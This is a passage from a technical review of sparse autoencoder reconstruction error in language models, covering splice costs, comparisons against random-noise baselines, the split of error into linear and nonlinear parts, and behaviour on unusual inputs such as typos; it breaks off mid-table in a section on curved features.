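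Gao and colleagues also compared the size of the reconstruction error with the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the loss increase followed a power law in the mean squared error, so a smaller error reliably meant better predictions. But for a given error in GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other designs did, and the relationship could break down when the researchers changed the number of active latents after training. The effect on predictions therefore depends on what an SAE leaves out as well as how much.

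### Splice costs in newer open models

Reported loss increases are smaller in open models, although the units make them hard to compare with GPT-4's. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced Gemma Scope SAEs into Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the language model to work better with the SAE, which closed 30–55% of the gap in loss between the spliced and original models and left 0.01 to 0.17 nats. This implies that splicing originally raised loss by 0.01–0.02 nats at the low end and 0.24–0.38 nats at the high end. Fine-tuning helped most with narrow SAEs, with SAEs that allow few active latents, and in larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these cases may have had a larger gap to begin with.

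Many recent comparisons use SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in its baseline collection, covering seven designs, three widths and six levels of sparsity on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench reports loss recovered relative to the zeroing baseline, so its scores cluster near the top of the scale.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines how well SAEs work on Gemma-2-2B after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. In two layers of the unpruned model, the SAEs recovered 99.0% of the loss while leaving about 13% of the variance unexplained. If zeroing those layers raises the loss by about 10 nats, the missing 1% means that splicing in the reconstruction raises it by 0.1 nats, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues' results imply. Deleting the half of the weights with the smallest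 values reduced the loss recovered in one of these layers to 95.4%. The shortfall more than quadrupled, from 1.0% to 4.6%, while the unexplained variance less than doubled, from 12.9% to 22.3%.

A gentler pruning method, SparseGPT, left the score in the other layer at 99.0%, although the unexplained variance rose from 13% to 18%. Either the extra error lay mostly in directions that the later layers don't use, or the score is too coarse to show it.

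*Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes Google's newer SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Every layer has SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100, and four selected layers of each model have SAEs with values of 10, 50 and 150. The team also fine-tuned a few SAEs to match the model's output as well as its activations. Splicing in an SAE with an L0 of 10 should degrade the model's output more than splicing in a denser one.

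### Performance on benchmark tasks

An average loss over random text could hide a collapse on a particular task. Anders and Bloom looked for this in early 2024 by giving GPT-2 small two reading tests while replacing the activations at one layer at a time with SAE reconstructions. They used SAEs that Bloom had released for each layer of the model's residual stream, each with about 24,000 latents and trained on 128-token passages.

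One test was Lambada, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The intact model answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Splicing in reconstructions at the early layers made little difference, but doing so at the late layers lowered accuracy appreciably. Anders and Bloom suggest that the late layers may have more features to represent, while all the SAEs had the same width.

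The results were reversed on the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next sentence. The intact model answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 0% when the reconstruction replaced the activation at an early layer, and to roughly 28%, about two-thirds of the original, when it did so at a late layer.

The length of the passages probably explains much of the difference. When Anders and Bloom ran the SAEs on 1,024-token stretches of web text, reconstruction was good for about the first 128 tokens, the length of the passages used in training. After that, the error and the number of active latents rose sharply, especially in the early layers, and splicing in the reconstruction increased the model's loss by more. The Children's Book passages were far longer than the training passages. An SAE trained on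 longer texts might have avoided the collapse, though longer texts may also be inherently harder to reconstruct.

Average loss was a poor guide to accuracy. Splicing in the reconstruction at layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss on Lambada, but accuracy was lower with layer 11. The effects on individual questions were erratic. A splice sometimes made the correct answer more likely, and these improvements offset some of the harm in the average.

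These results come from one small 2019 model and some of the earliest public SAEs, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The sensitivity to text length is more worrying for auditing. Two commenters on the post disagreed about this, and neither had data to settle the question. One argued that SAEs that fail on text slightly outside their training data are a problem for detecting a model that behaves well until it meets an unusual situation. The other replied that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations, in which case the SAE might still work.

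Few later studies have tested spliced models on tasks in this way. Chen and colleagues did so with MMLU (exam knowledge), HellaSwag (common-sense predictions about everyday events) and TruthfulQA (resistance to popular misconceptions). They report that fine-tuning the model around the SAE improved its results with the SAE in place, so some of the performance lost in the plain splice could be recovered.

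### Splicing several layers at once

The performance drops described so far come from splicing in an SAE at a single layer. Tracing a computation through a model requires SAEs at several layers, and researchers would like to splice them all in to see how the latents at one layer depend on those at an earlier one. Performance drops very steeply when they do.

Chen and colleagues replaced activations in Llama-3.1-8B with reconstructions from Llama Scope SAEs, which had 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. When they did this at layers 10, 20 and 30, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five SAEs, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was almost 10. That is worse than the loss of a model that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency, and not far from the 11.8 nats of guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens. With seven SAEs, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28,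 the loss was 7.83. Because this is lower than the loss with five, the loss seems to depend on which layers are replaced as well as how many.

Each SAE spliced into a model probably makes the next one's reconstruction worse. SAEs that each raise the loss by a few tenths of a nat when spliced in alone can together push it up to 8 or 10, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of an intact model. After an earlier splice, the activations that reach it differ slightly from any it saw in training, so it makes a larger error, which it passes on to the next SAE.

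Anders and Bloom had seen signs of this in GPT-2 small. They spliced one layer and ran each later layer's SAE on the resulting activations. Splicing an early layer tended to increase the later SAEs' errors and, in most cases, the number of active latents. The layer 9 SAE did badly whichever earlier layer they spliced. They did not know why, but thought layer 9 might perform some essential function whose inputs all the earlier SAEs miss.

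Fine-tuning Llama around the SAEs reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The loss with three SAEs after fine-tuning was lower than with a single SAE and no fine-tuning. But the SAEs then describe a slightly different model from the one the researchers set out to explain.

### Is the error worse than random noise?

A splice always changes the activation, and changing an activation usually makes predictions worse. Some of the damage might therefore come from the size of the change, whatever its direction. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (March 2024), Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions do considerably more damage than random changes of the same size.

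He used Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens. For each token he measured the distance ε between the activation and its reconstruction, then chose a random point at the same distance from the activation. He compared the effect of replacing the activation with the reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with the random point. If an SAE's errors were like random noise, the two replacements would do about the same damage.

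Besides the loss, he measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities that the model assigns before and after the change. If *P*(*t*) is the original probability of token *t* and *Q*(*t*) the new one, it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 20%, a wrong token A 70%, and a wrong token B 10%. If a splice swaps the probabilities of A and B, the loss doesn't change, because the correct token still has 20%, but the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 7, or about 1.17 nats. One reader doubted that such changes always matter, since some may be noise that nobody needs to explain. Gurnee replied that tokens to which the original model gave a low probability contribute little to the KL divergence.

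At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, and the increase in loss was 2 to 4 times as large. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards, so the difference was not caused by a few tokens with extreme values.

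These SAEs used a penalty that makes reconstructions too short, and this shrinkage could have explained the damage. Gurnee ran two tests, which showed that the harm came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length. When he kept the original activation's direction but gave it the reconstruction's shorter length, the predictions hardly changed. When he stretched the reconstruction back to the original length, the damage was slightly greater than before.

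Errors on neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another, which independent random errors would not do, so he also tried replacing the activation of just one token, the 32nd in each passage. The total damage was smaller, but the reconstruction still changed the prediction at that token more than twice as much as the random point did.

The size of the gap varied widely between tokens. For some tokens at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points as far from the activation as the reconstruction was, and compared the reconstruction with them. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, but many were far worse. Rare tokens were no more likely to have a large gap than common ones. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, so the cause is probably something in their context that SAEs at different layers all represent badly.

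Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the error might not make the reconstruction more faithful to the model's computation. He listed several possible causes, including features that are active too often for a sparse dictionary and features that aren't single directions. The first possibility on his list, however, was that a random point is a bad comparison.

### A fairer comparison

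A random point is a poor comparison for an SAE's reconstruction because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If a later layer reads one particular direction, a random error changes that reading by only about 3.6% of the error's length. An error of the same length along that direction changes the reading by the full length. Activations also don't spread evenly over the space. Gurnee gave the example of a model with 1,000 dimensions that uses only 500 of them. About half the squared length of a random change would fall in the unused dimensions, but an SAE's error would mostly stay within the 500 that the model uses.

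A reader of Gurnee's post took the gap as tentative evidence in favor of SAEs. Networks that use superposition need to ignore the faint false signals that overlapping features produce. A small random change is spread over many features, so its effect on each may stay below the threshold at which the model reacts. If an SAE has learned the model's real feature directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error is concentrated on a few features and crosses the threshold. Gurnee found this plausible but incomplete, because it would make nearly every reconstruction unusually harmful, and many were not.

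Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied without SAEs how far an activation can move before the model's predictions change. They took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, pushed them gradually in a chosen direction, and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. They found a plateau around real activations, where the predictions barely changed until the push reached a certain size. The plateau ended sooner when they pushed towards the activation of an unrelated text than when they pushed in a random direction. Completely random directions, like those Gurnee had used, had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

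Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in that design. Moving from an activation *x* towards another activation *y* means adding a multiple of *y* − *x*, which partly erases *x*. This erasure does damage that an SAE's error need not do. They replaced this baseline with the difference between two *other* activations, *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't involve *x*. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is also a sum of feature directions, some with negative signs. In a second version, they replaced *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> with random vectors that have the covariance of real activations.

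They reproduced Gurnee's result with his original baseline. With either of the new baselines, the random changes did about as much damage as the SAE at layer 6, where they ran most of their tests. At other layers the gap generally narrowed, but by widely varying amounts, and they did not explain why. Engels and colleagues say this work shows that the effect disappears, which is a little stronger than the layer-by-layer results support. Heimersheim also added a note to his earlier post, saying that the flaw might largely explain its finding about sensitive directions.

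The new baseline removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological, because an SAE's error is about as harmful as other changes of the same length that have the statistical shape of real activations. The baseline doesn't show that the error consists of missing features, though. The random vectors did about as much damage as the differences between real activations, so covariance alone seems to account for most of the harm, and an error could do as much damage without containing any nameable concept.

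Lee and Heimersheim's baseline does more damage than the earlier one, but the SAE's reconstruction does as much as before, so their result doesn't change the figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute or the collapse with five SAEs. An SAE is also meant to capture what a model uses. A good one should leave out the parts of an activation that matter least, so its errors should do less damage than random ones of the same size. SAEs trained on the model's output show that this is possible, since they make large errors that change its predictions very little. For ordinary SAEs, Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that a linear map can predict from the activation and the part that it can't. Each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither could be dismissed as harmless.

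## What is the error made of?

The splice cost shows that a language model depends on what an SAE leaves out, but not what the missing part is. Engels and colleagues investigated this by trying to predict the error from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. A linear formula predicted about half of the error vector, and another predicted the vector's length even better. They concluded that much of the error consists of features the dictionary lacks, and that the SAE itself adds most of the unpredictable part. The evidence for the missing features is fairly good, but the claim about the unpredictable part is weaker, partly because of how they defined that part.

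### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations per layer. They fitted their formulas to 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest. They examined 329 SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections.

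Discarding the early tokens probably also removed many of the massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token of each text reduces PC1's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. They calculated the shares for the two Gemma models without leaving out that token, so the effect there is less certain.

The score for each formula is R², the share of the variance in the target that the formula explains. An R² of 1 means the formula predicts the target perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

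To predict the size of the error on a token, Engels and colleagues used a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with the same weights *a* for every token:

$$\|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot x + c$$

They report that the full activation predicts the error's size with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 across widths, L0 values, layers and models, with the lowest scores in the first few and last few layers. On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation was a better predictor than the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's own prediction loss, except in the first few layers, where the identity of the token was better.

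Predicting the error vector itself requires a matrix *B* instead of a single list of weights:

$$e \approx Bx + c$$

Here R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. Shrinkage could have produced only some of this predictability. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix only corrected for this, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 rather than the measured value of around 0.5.

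The third formula predicts a larger SAE's squared error on a token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on the same token by a constant, without using the activation. Engels and colleagues tested it on every pair of SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. R² was high for every pair, although it fell as the difference in width grew. Larger SAEs therefore make smaller errors, but their errors are largest on mostly the same tokens. SAE designers can use a small SAE, which takes less compute to train, to predict fairly well where a larger one will do badly.

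### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use the matrix *B* to divide the error in two. They call the part that *B* predicts the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. They define the nonlinear FVU as the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction. It is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by 1 − R².

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30, and a linear map predicts half of its error. Its nonlinear FVU is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. Suppose a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.20, and a linear map predicts a quarter of its error. Its nonlinear FVU is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The wider SAE's error is smaller only because the linear part is smaller.

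Engels and colleagues found that, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU for a given L0 stayed about the same while the width grew by orders of magnitude. On individual tokens too, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error mostly did not. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear FVU.

At the other layers they examined, two in each Gemma model, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. The size of the decline is uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at those layers. Still, the decline means that the finding of constant nonlinear error applies to middle layers and does not hold in general.

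At layer 20 they also extrapolated to larger dictionaries by drawing a horizontal line through the nonlinear FVU and fitting a power law plus a constant to the total FVU, as Gao and colleagues had done for GPT-4. The constant lay above the horizontal line, which would mean that some linear error remains at any width. They attributed the part of the linear error that shrinks with width to features that wider dictionaries pick up. These conclusions depend on the nonlinear error staying flat in dictionaries larger than anyone had trained for that model.

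### Do the two parts differ in kind?

One can split any vector into a predictable part and a remainder, so the split is interesting only if the two parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues compared them in several ways.

One comparison reuses the formula for the error's size. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features with strengths *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, .... Its squared length is the sum of the *w*<sub>i</sub>², while a linear formula can produce any weighted sum of the strengths. If each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength *s*<sub>i</sub>, weighting it by *s*<sub>i</sub> gives the squared length exactly, because *s*<sub>i</sub> × *s*<sub>i</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub>². If the strengths vary, the match is imperfect but still close. For Poisson-distributed strengths with a mean of 1, the correlation is 3/√11, or 0.90. (The paper gives 0.73, which seems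 to be an arithmetic slip.) A vector whose squared length is hard to predict from the activation is therefore less likely to be a sum of the activation's features.

The squared length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable, as expected under the linear representation hypothesis. Across the 329 SAEs, the score was notably lower for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

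Engels and colleagues next trained a new SAE on each part of the error. They used the error of a single Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 latents, because its linear and nonlinear parts were about the same size. After about 100 million tokens of training, the SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, and the SAE for the linear error about 0.54. To compare how interpretable the latents were, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly. They then tested whether the model could use the explanation to predict when the latent would be active on other texts. Across 1,000 latents from each SAE, those from the SAE trained on the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

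These differences are in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small and come from one starting SAE. An SAE that explains 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error has found some sparse structure there, unless it would do as well on noise with the same covariance. A five-point difference in interpretability is not enough to show that one part of the error contains missing features and the other contains none.

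The earlier finding that each part of the error raises the loss roughly in proportion to its size comes from the last comparison. The reconstruction plus the linear error, and separately the reconstruction plus the nonlinear error, were spliced into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to measure how much of the lost performance each part recovered. The linear error recovered perhaps slightly more than its size would suggest.

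### A better encoder

The nonlinear error might come from the encoder. In inference-time optimization, researchers keep the trained decoder's directions but replace the encoder with a stronger algorithm for choosing which directions to activate and how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used this method to measure how much reconstruction quality the ordinary encoder loses.

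The amortization gap is how far the encoder falls short of the best sparse combination. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find the best combination for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the standard type of encoder, a linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one, always has a gap when the true features are sparse enough for an ideal method to recover them from the activation.

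Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which builds a reconstruction one latent at a time. At each step, it finds the latent whose direction best matches what the reconstruction is still missing, adds it to the active set, and adjusts the strengths of the active latents to reduce the remaining error. They stopped it on each token once it had activated as many latents as the original encoder, so that they could compare the two at equal sparsity.

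Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear FVU, which suggests that the algorithm fixes easy errors such as shrinkage, which are linear. The improvement is only a lower bound on the amortization gap, since a greedy search can also miss the best combination of decoder directions. The decoder was also trained with the weaker encoder, so its directions may suit that encoder better than a stronger one.

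Engels and colleagues had a little more success with information from earlier in the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and what the attention and feed-forward parts of the next layer add to it. Gemma Scope has SAEs for each of these, so they used the reconstructions from each SAE to predict the layer 20 error. These predicted 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. The other SAEs' reconstructions therefore contain some of what the layer 20 SAE misses, but most of it is absent, or at least not in a form that a linear map can use.

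### Three sources of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues proposed a model of what activations contain. They adopted the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that only some concepts are directions. An activation is then a sparse sum of features, each with a direction *y*<sub>i</sub> and a strength *w*<sub>i</sub>, plus a dense component that no short sum of directions captures:

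$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

The dense component could be noise, or something the model represents in a nonlinear way. They assume that an SAE with *m* latents learns the *m* most common features, but learns them imperfectly, with slightly wrong directions *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> and strengths *ŵ*<sub>i</sub>. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

$$e = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\right) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

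The final sum contains the features the dictionary lacks. The middle sum contains the SAE's mistakes about features it does have, which Engels and colleagues call introduced error. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4, 0.5), the 0.4 missing from the second component is introduced error.

They suggest that the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. This would explain the main findings. A wider dictionary has fewer absent features, so its linear error shrinks, as does its share of the total. The total levels off because the dense component and the introduced error stay about the same. If this is right, one SAE's nonlinear error should also help predict where a larger SAE will go wrong. Adding that error to the third formula reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

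Linking the measured parts to these sources requires assuming that no linear map can predict any of the introduced error, and that the dense component and the absent features are orthogonal to the learned features. If a linear map can predict some of the introduced error, the method underestimates that error and overestimates the dense component. If the absent features overlap with the learned ones, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error.

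They tested the method on reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE, which are sparse sums of known directions, by passing them back through the same SAE. They switched off some latents to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The table gives the correlation between the amount of noise they added and the amount their method estimated.

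| Noise added to | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Input (simulated dense component) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output (simulated introduced error) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method separated the two well, although the 0.14 means that some of the nonlinear error may come from the dense component.

A second test went badly. Engels and colleagues generated artificial activations as sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated an SAE's reconstruction by leaving out some of the directions. They added no noise, so the only error came from the missing features, and under the model the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, the nonlinear error rose and then fell as they left out more directions. They did not find this very surprising, since other research had shown that random vectors are a poor substitute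 for real activations.

### What does linear predictability show?

The failed test may deserve more weight than that, because it follows from how they define nonlinear error. Write *P*(*v*) for the best linear prediction of any quantity *v* from the activation *x*. The best prediction of *x* from itself is *x*, so the linear error is *P*(*x* − *x̂*) = *x* − *P*(*x̂*). The nonlinear error is whatever remains:

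$$e - P(e) = (x - \hat{x}) - (x - P(\hat{x})) = P(\hat{x}) - \hat{x}$$

The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's *reconstruction* that isn't a linear function of the activation, with its sign flipped. An SAE that always outputs the same vector has none, and neither does a perfect SAE, but any SAE between these extremes can have some.

Features missing from the SAE are enough to produce nonlinear error. In the smallest case of superposition, two rare features share one line, and one moves the activation *x* to +1 while the other moves it to −1. If an SAE reconstructs the first feature exactly and lacks the second, its error is −1 when the second feature is active and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error is about *x*/2, which gives +½ when the first feature is active and −½ when the second is, so it misses by ½ in both cases. Half of the error's variance is therefore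 nonlinear, although the SAE has introduced no error of its own and there is no dense component.

| Features the SAE has learned | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The nonlinear part rises and falls as the SAE learns more, as it did in the test with random directions. The underlying problem is that superposition conflicts with the assumption about right angles. When a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, the features the SAE hasn't learned can't all be at right angles to the ones it has, and no linear map can separate them cleanly.

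How much this matters depends on how crowded real activations are. The failed test had 25 directions per dimension, while the successful one used an SAE with 16,000 latents in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, or fewer than five per dimension. If Olah is right that models have far more features than the largest dictionaries, the crowded case may be the more realistic one. The nonlinear error would also look roughly constant over a range of widths near its peak, so its flatness at the middle layers doesn't establish that widening can never remove it.

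An SAE's error can also be highly predictable when the SAE explains nothing, because the error then equals the activation minus its average, and a linear map can predict all of it. An R² of 0.5 therefore shows that the SAE left out much that a linear map can read from the activation, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is thousands of nameable features or a dense component. In the successful test, simulated dense noise appeared as linear error.

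The better evidence for absent features is that the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and that Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that supply information the smaller ones lacked. The evidence for introduced error is more mixed. If most of the nonlinear error came from an encoder choosing the wrong latents, gradient pursuit should have reduced it. The fault could instead lie in the decoder's directions, which gradient pursuit doesn't change. In Delisle and Tan's repeated training runs, only 44–68% of all latents had a close match in another run, even after they had dealt with PC1. Either each SAE learns a different subset of a much larger set of features, or many of the directions don't correspond to features of the model at all.

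### Later tests of the split

*Resurrecting the Salmon* is one of the few papers to repeat this analysis directly. It compares SAEs trained only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers, with Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the linear error consists largely of features missing from the dictionary, a dictionary with fewer subjects to cover should leave less of it. As expected, the medical SAEs' errors were less predictable from the activation than Gemma Scope's, both in size and as vectors.

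The medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU than Gemma Scope's, however. The study describes their residual as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance, so the nonlinear part grew even though the total error shrank. Engels and colleagues' model doesn't predict that growth, since a narrower subject shouldn't make an SAE introduce more error. The algebra above makes it less strange, because an SAE that reconstructs more of the activation from sparse latents can easily have an output that is further from any linear function of the activation.

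Engels and colleagues proposed that designers could let a dense channel carry the material that SAEs resist learning. *ReSAE* (2026) tests a related idea. Before training the SAE, it removes a component that a linear map can predict, so the latents only have to account for the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, the resulting SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones did, but the model's loss recovered better when the researchers spliced in SAEs at several layers at once. This suggests that the parts of an error shouldn't be judged by their variance alone. When Engels and colleagues spliced in an SAE at one layer, each part of the error did damage in proportion to its size, but this may not hold when errors pass from one SAE to the next.

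### Which inputs carry more error?

Larger SAEs mostly go wrong on the same tokens as smaller ones, so some text must be hard for SAEs in general. The length of the text is part of the reason, as Anders and Bloom found with GPT-2. The error may also grow when a text's content is unlike the training data, which would matter for the kind of auditing that commenters on their work debated.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this with typos. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and trained SAEs on the same text. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text divided into tokens. The stories contain almost no spelling mistakes, so typos were new to both the model and the SAEs.

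As more words were misspelled, the number of distinct latents active in a passage rose almost linearly, reaching nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo. The reconstruction error also tended to rise. An energy score combines the two by adding the error, relative to its typical size in training, to the strengths of the active latents, with more weight on rarer latents. With typos in half the words, the average score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without typos. The score could also distinguish TinyStories from Shakespeare and modern poetry.

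We can't tell from an 8% rise in a combined score how much the error alone grew. Suresh and colleagues used SAEs with the standard activity penalty, and these can activate extra latents when the input is strange. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents, so more of the misfit would presumably appear as error. A rise in the error might even help an auditor, since an unusually large error is a sign that the explanation for that input is less reliable.

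Typos also affect full-sized models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when one word in twenty had a typo. An SAE at layer 19 had more active latents on the misspelled questions. Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional latents as spurious concepts that distract the model. These latents could also be the SAE's response to activations it fits badly, because its loss doesn't train it to handle unfamiliar activations sensibly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the same point about SAEs in general, and adds that a latent's inactivity on unfamiliar inputs doesn't prove that it detects its concept reliably.

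Milder changes seem to do less harm. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) measured SAEs for two models on 500 Wikipedia documents and on held-out samples from a training mix of chat logs and general text. The loss recovered was high on both, although it is a lenient metric and Wikipedia is not unusual text. The SAEs for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, had been trained on the base model. The study cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs generally transfer well between base and instruction-tuned versions of a model.

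An SAE that transfers well on average can still miss specific features. Kissane and colleagues also studied how chat models represent refusing a harmful request, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites their finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text lacked features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained mostly on such text can reconstruct most activations well and still leave the representation of refusal in the error.

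## Can a sparse sum of directions represent everything in an activation?

A dictionary trained on better data can fill gaps like a missing refusal feature. Other parts of the error may remain with any dictionary, because an SAE can only add up a few directions, and an activation may contain structure that doesn't take that form. That possibility threatens what Lakatos called the hard core of a research programme, the claims its members refuse to give up when results go against them. For SAEs, the hard core is roughly that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction stands for one concept.

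A sparse sum of directions could fail to represent everything in an activation if a concept needs more than one direction, if the network stores a concept in the size of a vector instead of its direction, or if some directions are active on almost every token, so that the full sum isn't sparse. Researchers have found examples of all three, but the examples don't show how much of the reconstruction error each problem causes.

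### Circles and onions

The days of the week form a cycle, so a single direction represents them badly. If a model placed the days in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends. Joshua Engels and others reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days in a circle, and the months too. A position on a circle takes two numbers, and neither means much alone. With Monday at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, and only their left–right position tells them apart.

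Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a temperature, an age or a colour, and plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. The points lay on smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. The points for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl.

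Gradually moving an activation from the typical position for one value to the typical position for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model does use these positions. This doesn't show that the model uses the curve, because two unrelated directions for Wednesday and Thursday would also produce a smooth change. The plots also can't show how much of an ordinary activation lies on such curves, because the sentences varied mainly in one respect.

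In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running vector. The smallest networks marked each token's place in the sequence by the size of its vector. For example, the first token's vector might have length 1, the second's 0.1 and the third's 0.01. The researchers call these onion representations because the network must identify the first token and subtract its vector before it can read the second.

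A sum of directions can still describe an onion vector, but no single direction represents "the second token". Learning the inner layers would also do little to reduce an SAE's error. In the example, the second and third tokens together hold about 1% of the squared length, so an SAE with an FVU of 1% could omit both. The larger networks in the same experiments used ordinary directions, so networks may use onions only when space is limited.

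### Covering a circle with straight pieces

An SAE can reconstruct a curved feature, but it pays for the curve in latents, in active latents or in error. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, and let the SAE activate one latent per point. A latent's direction is a straight ray from the centre, and its strength sets how far along the ray the reconstruction lies. The ray meets the circle at only one point, so the reconstruction is exact there and gets worse on either side. If a point is an angle δ away from the nearest ray, the best reconstruction on that ray misses it by a distance of sin δ. With *n* evenly spaced rays, δ is at most π/*n*, and the average squared error is

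$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

Because the points have an average of zero and a squared length of 1, this is also the FVU.

| Latents on the circle | FVU with one active latent |
|---|---|
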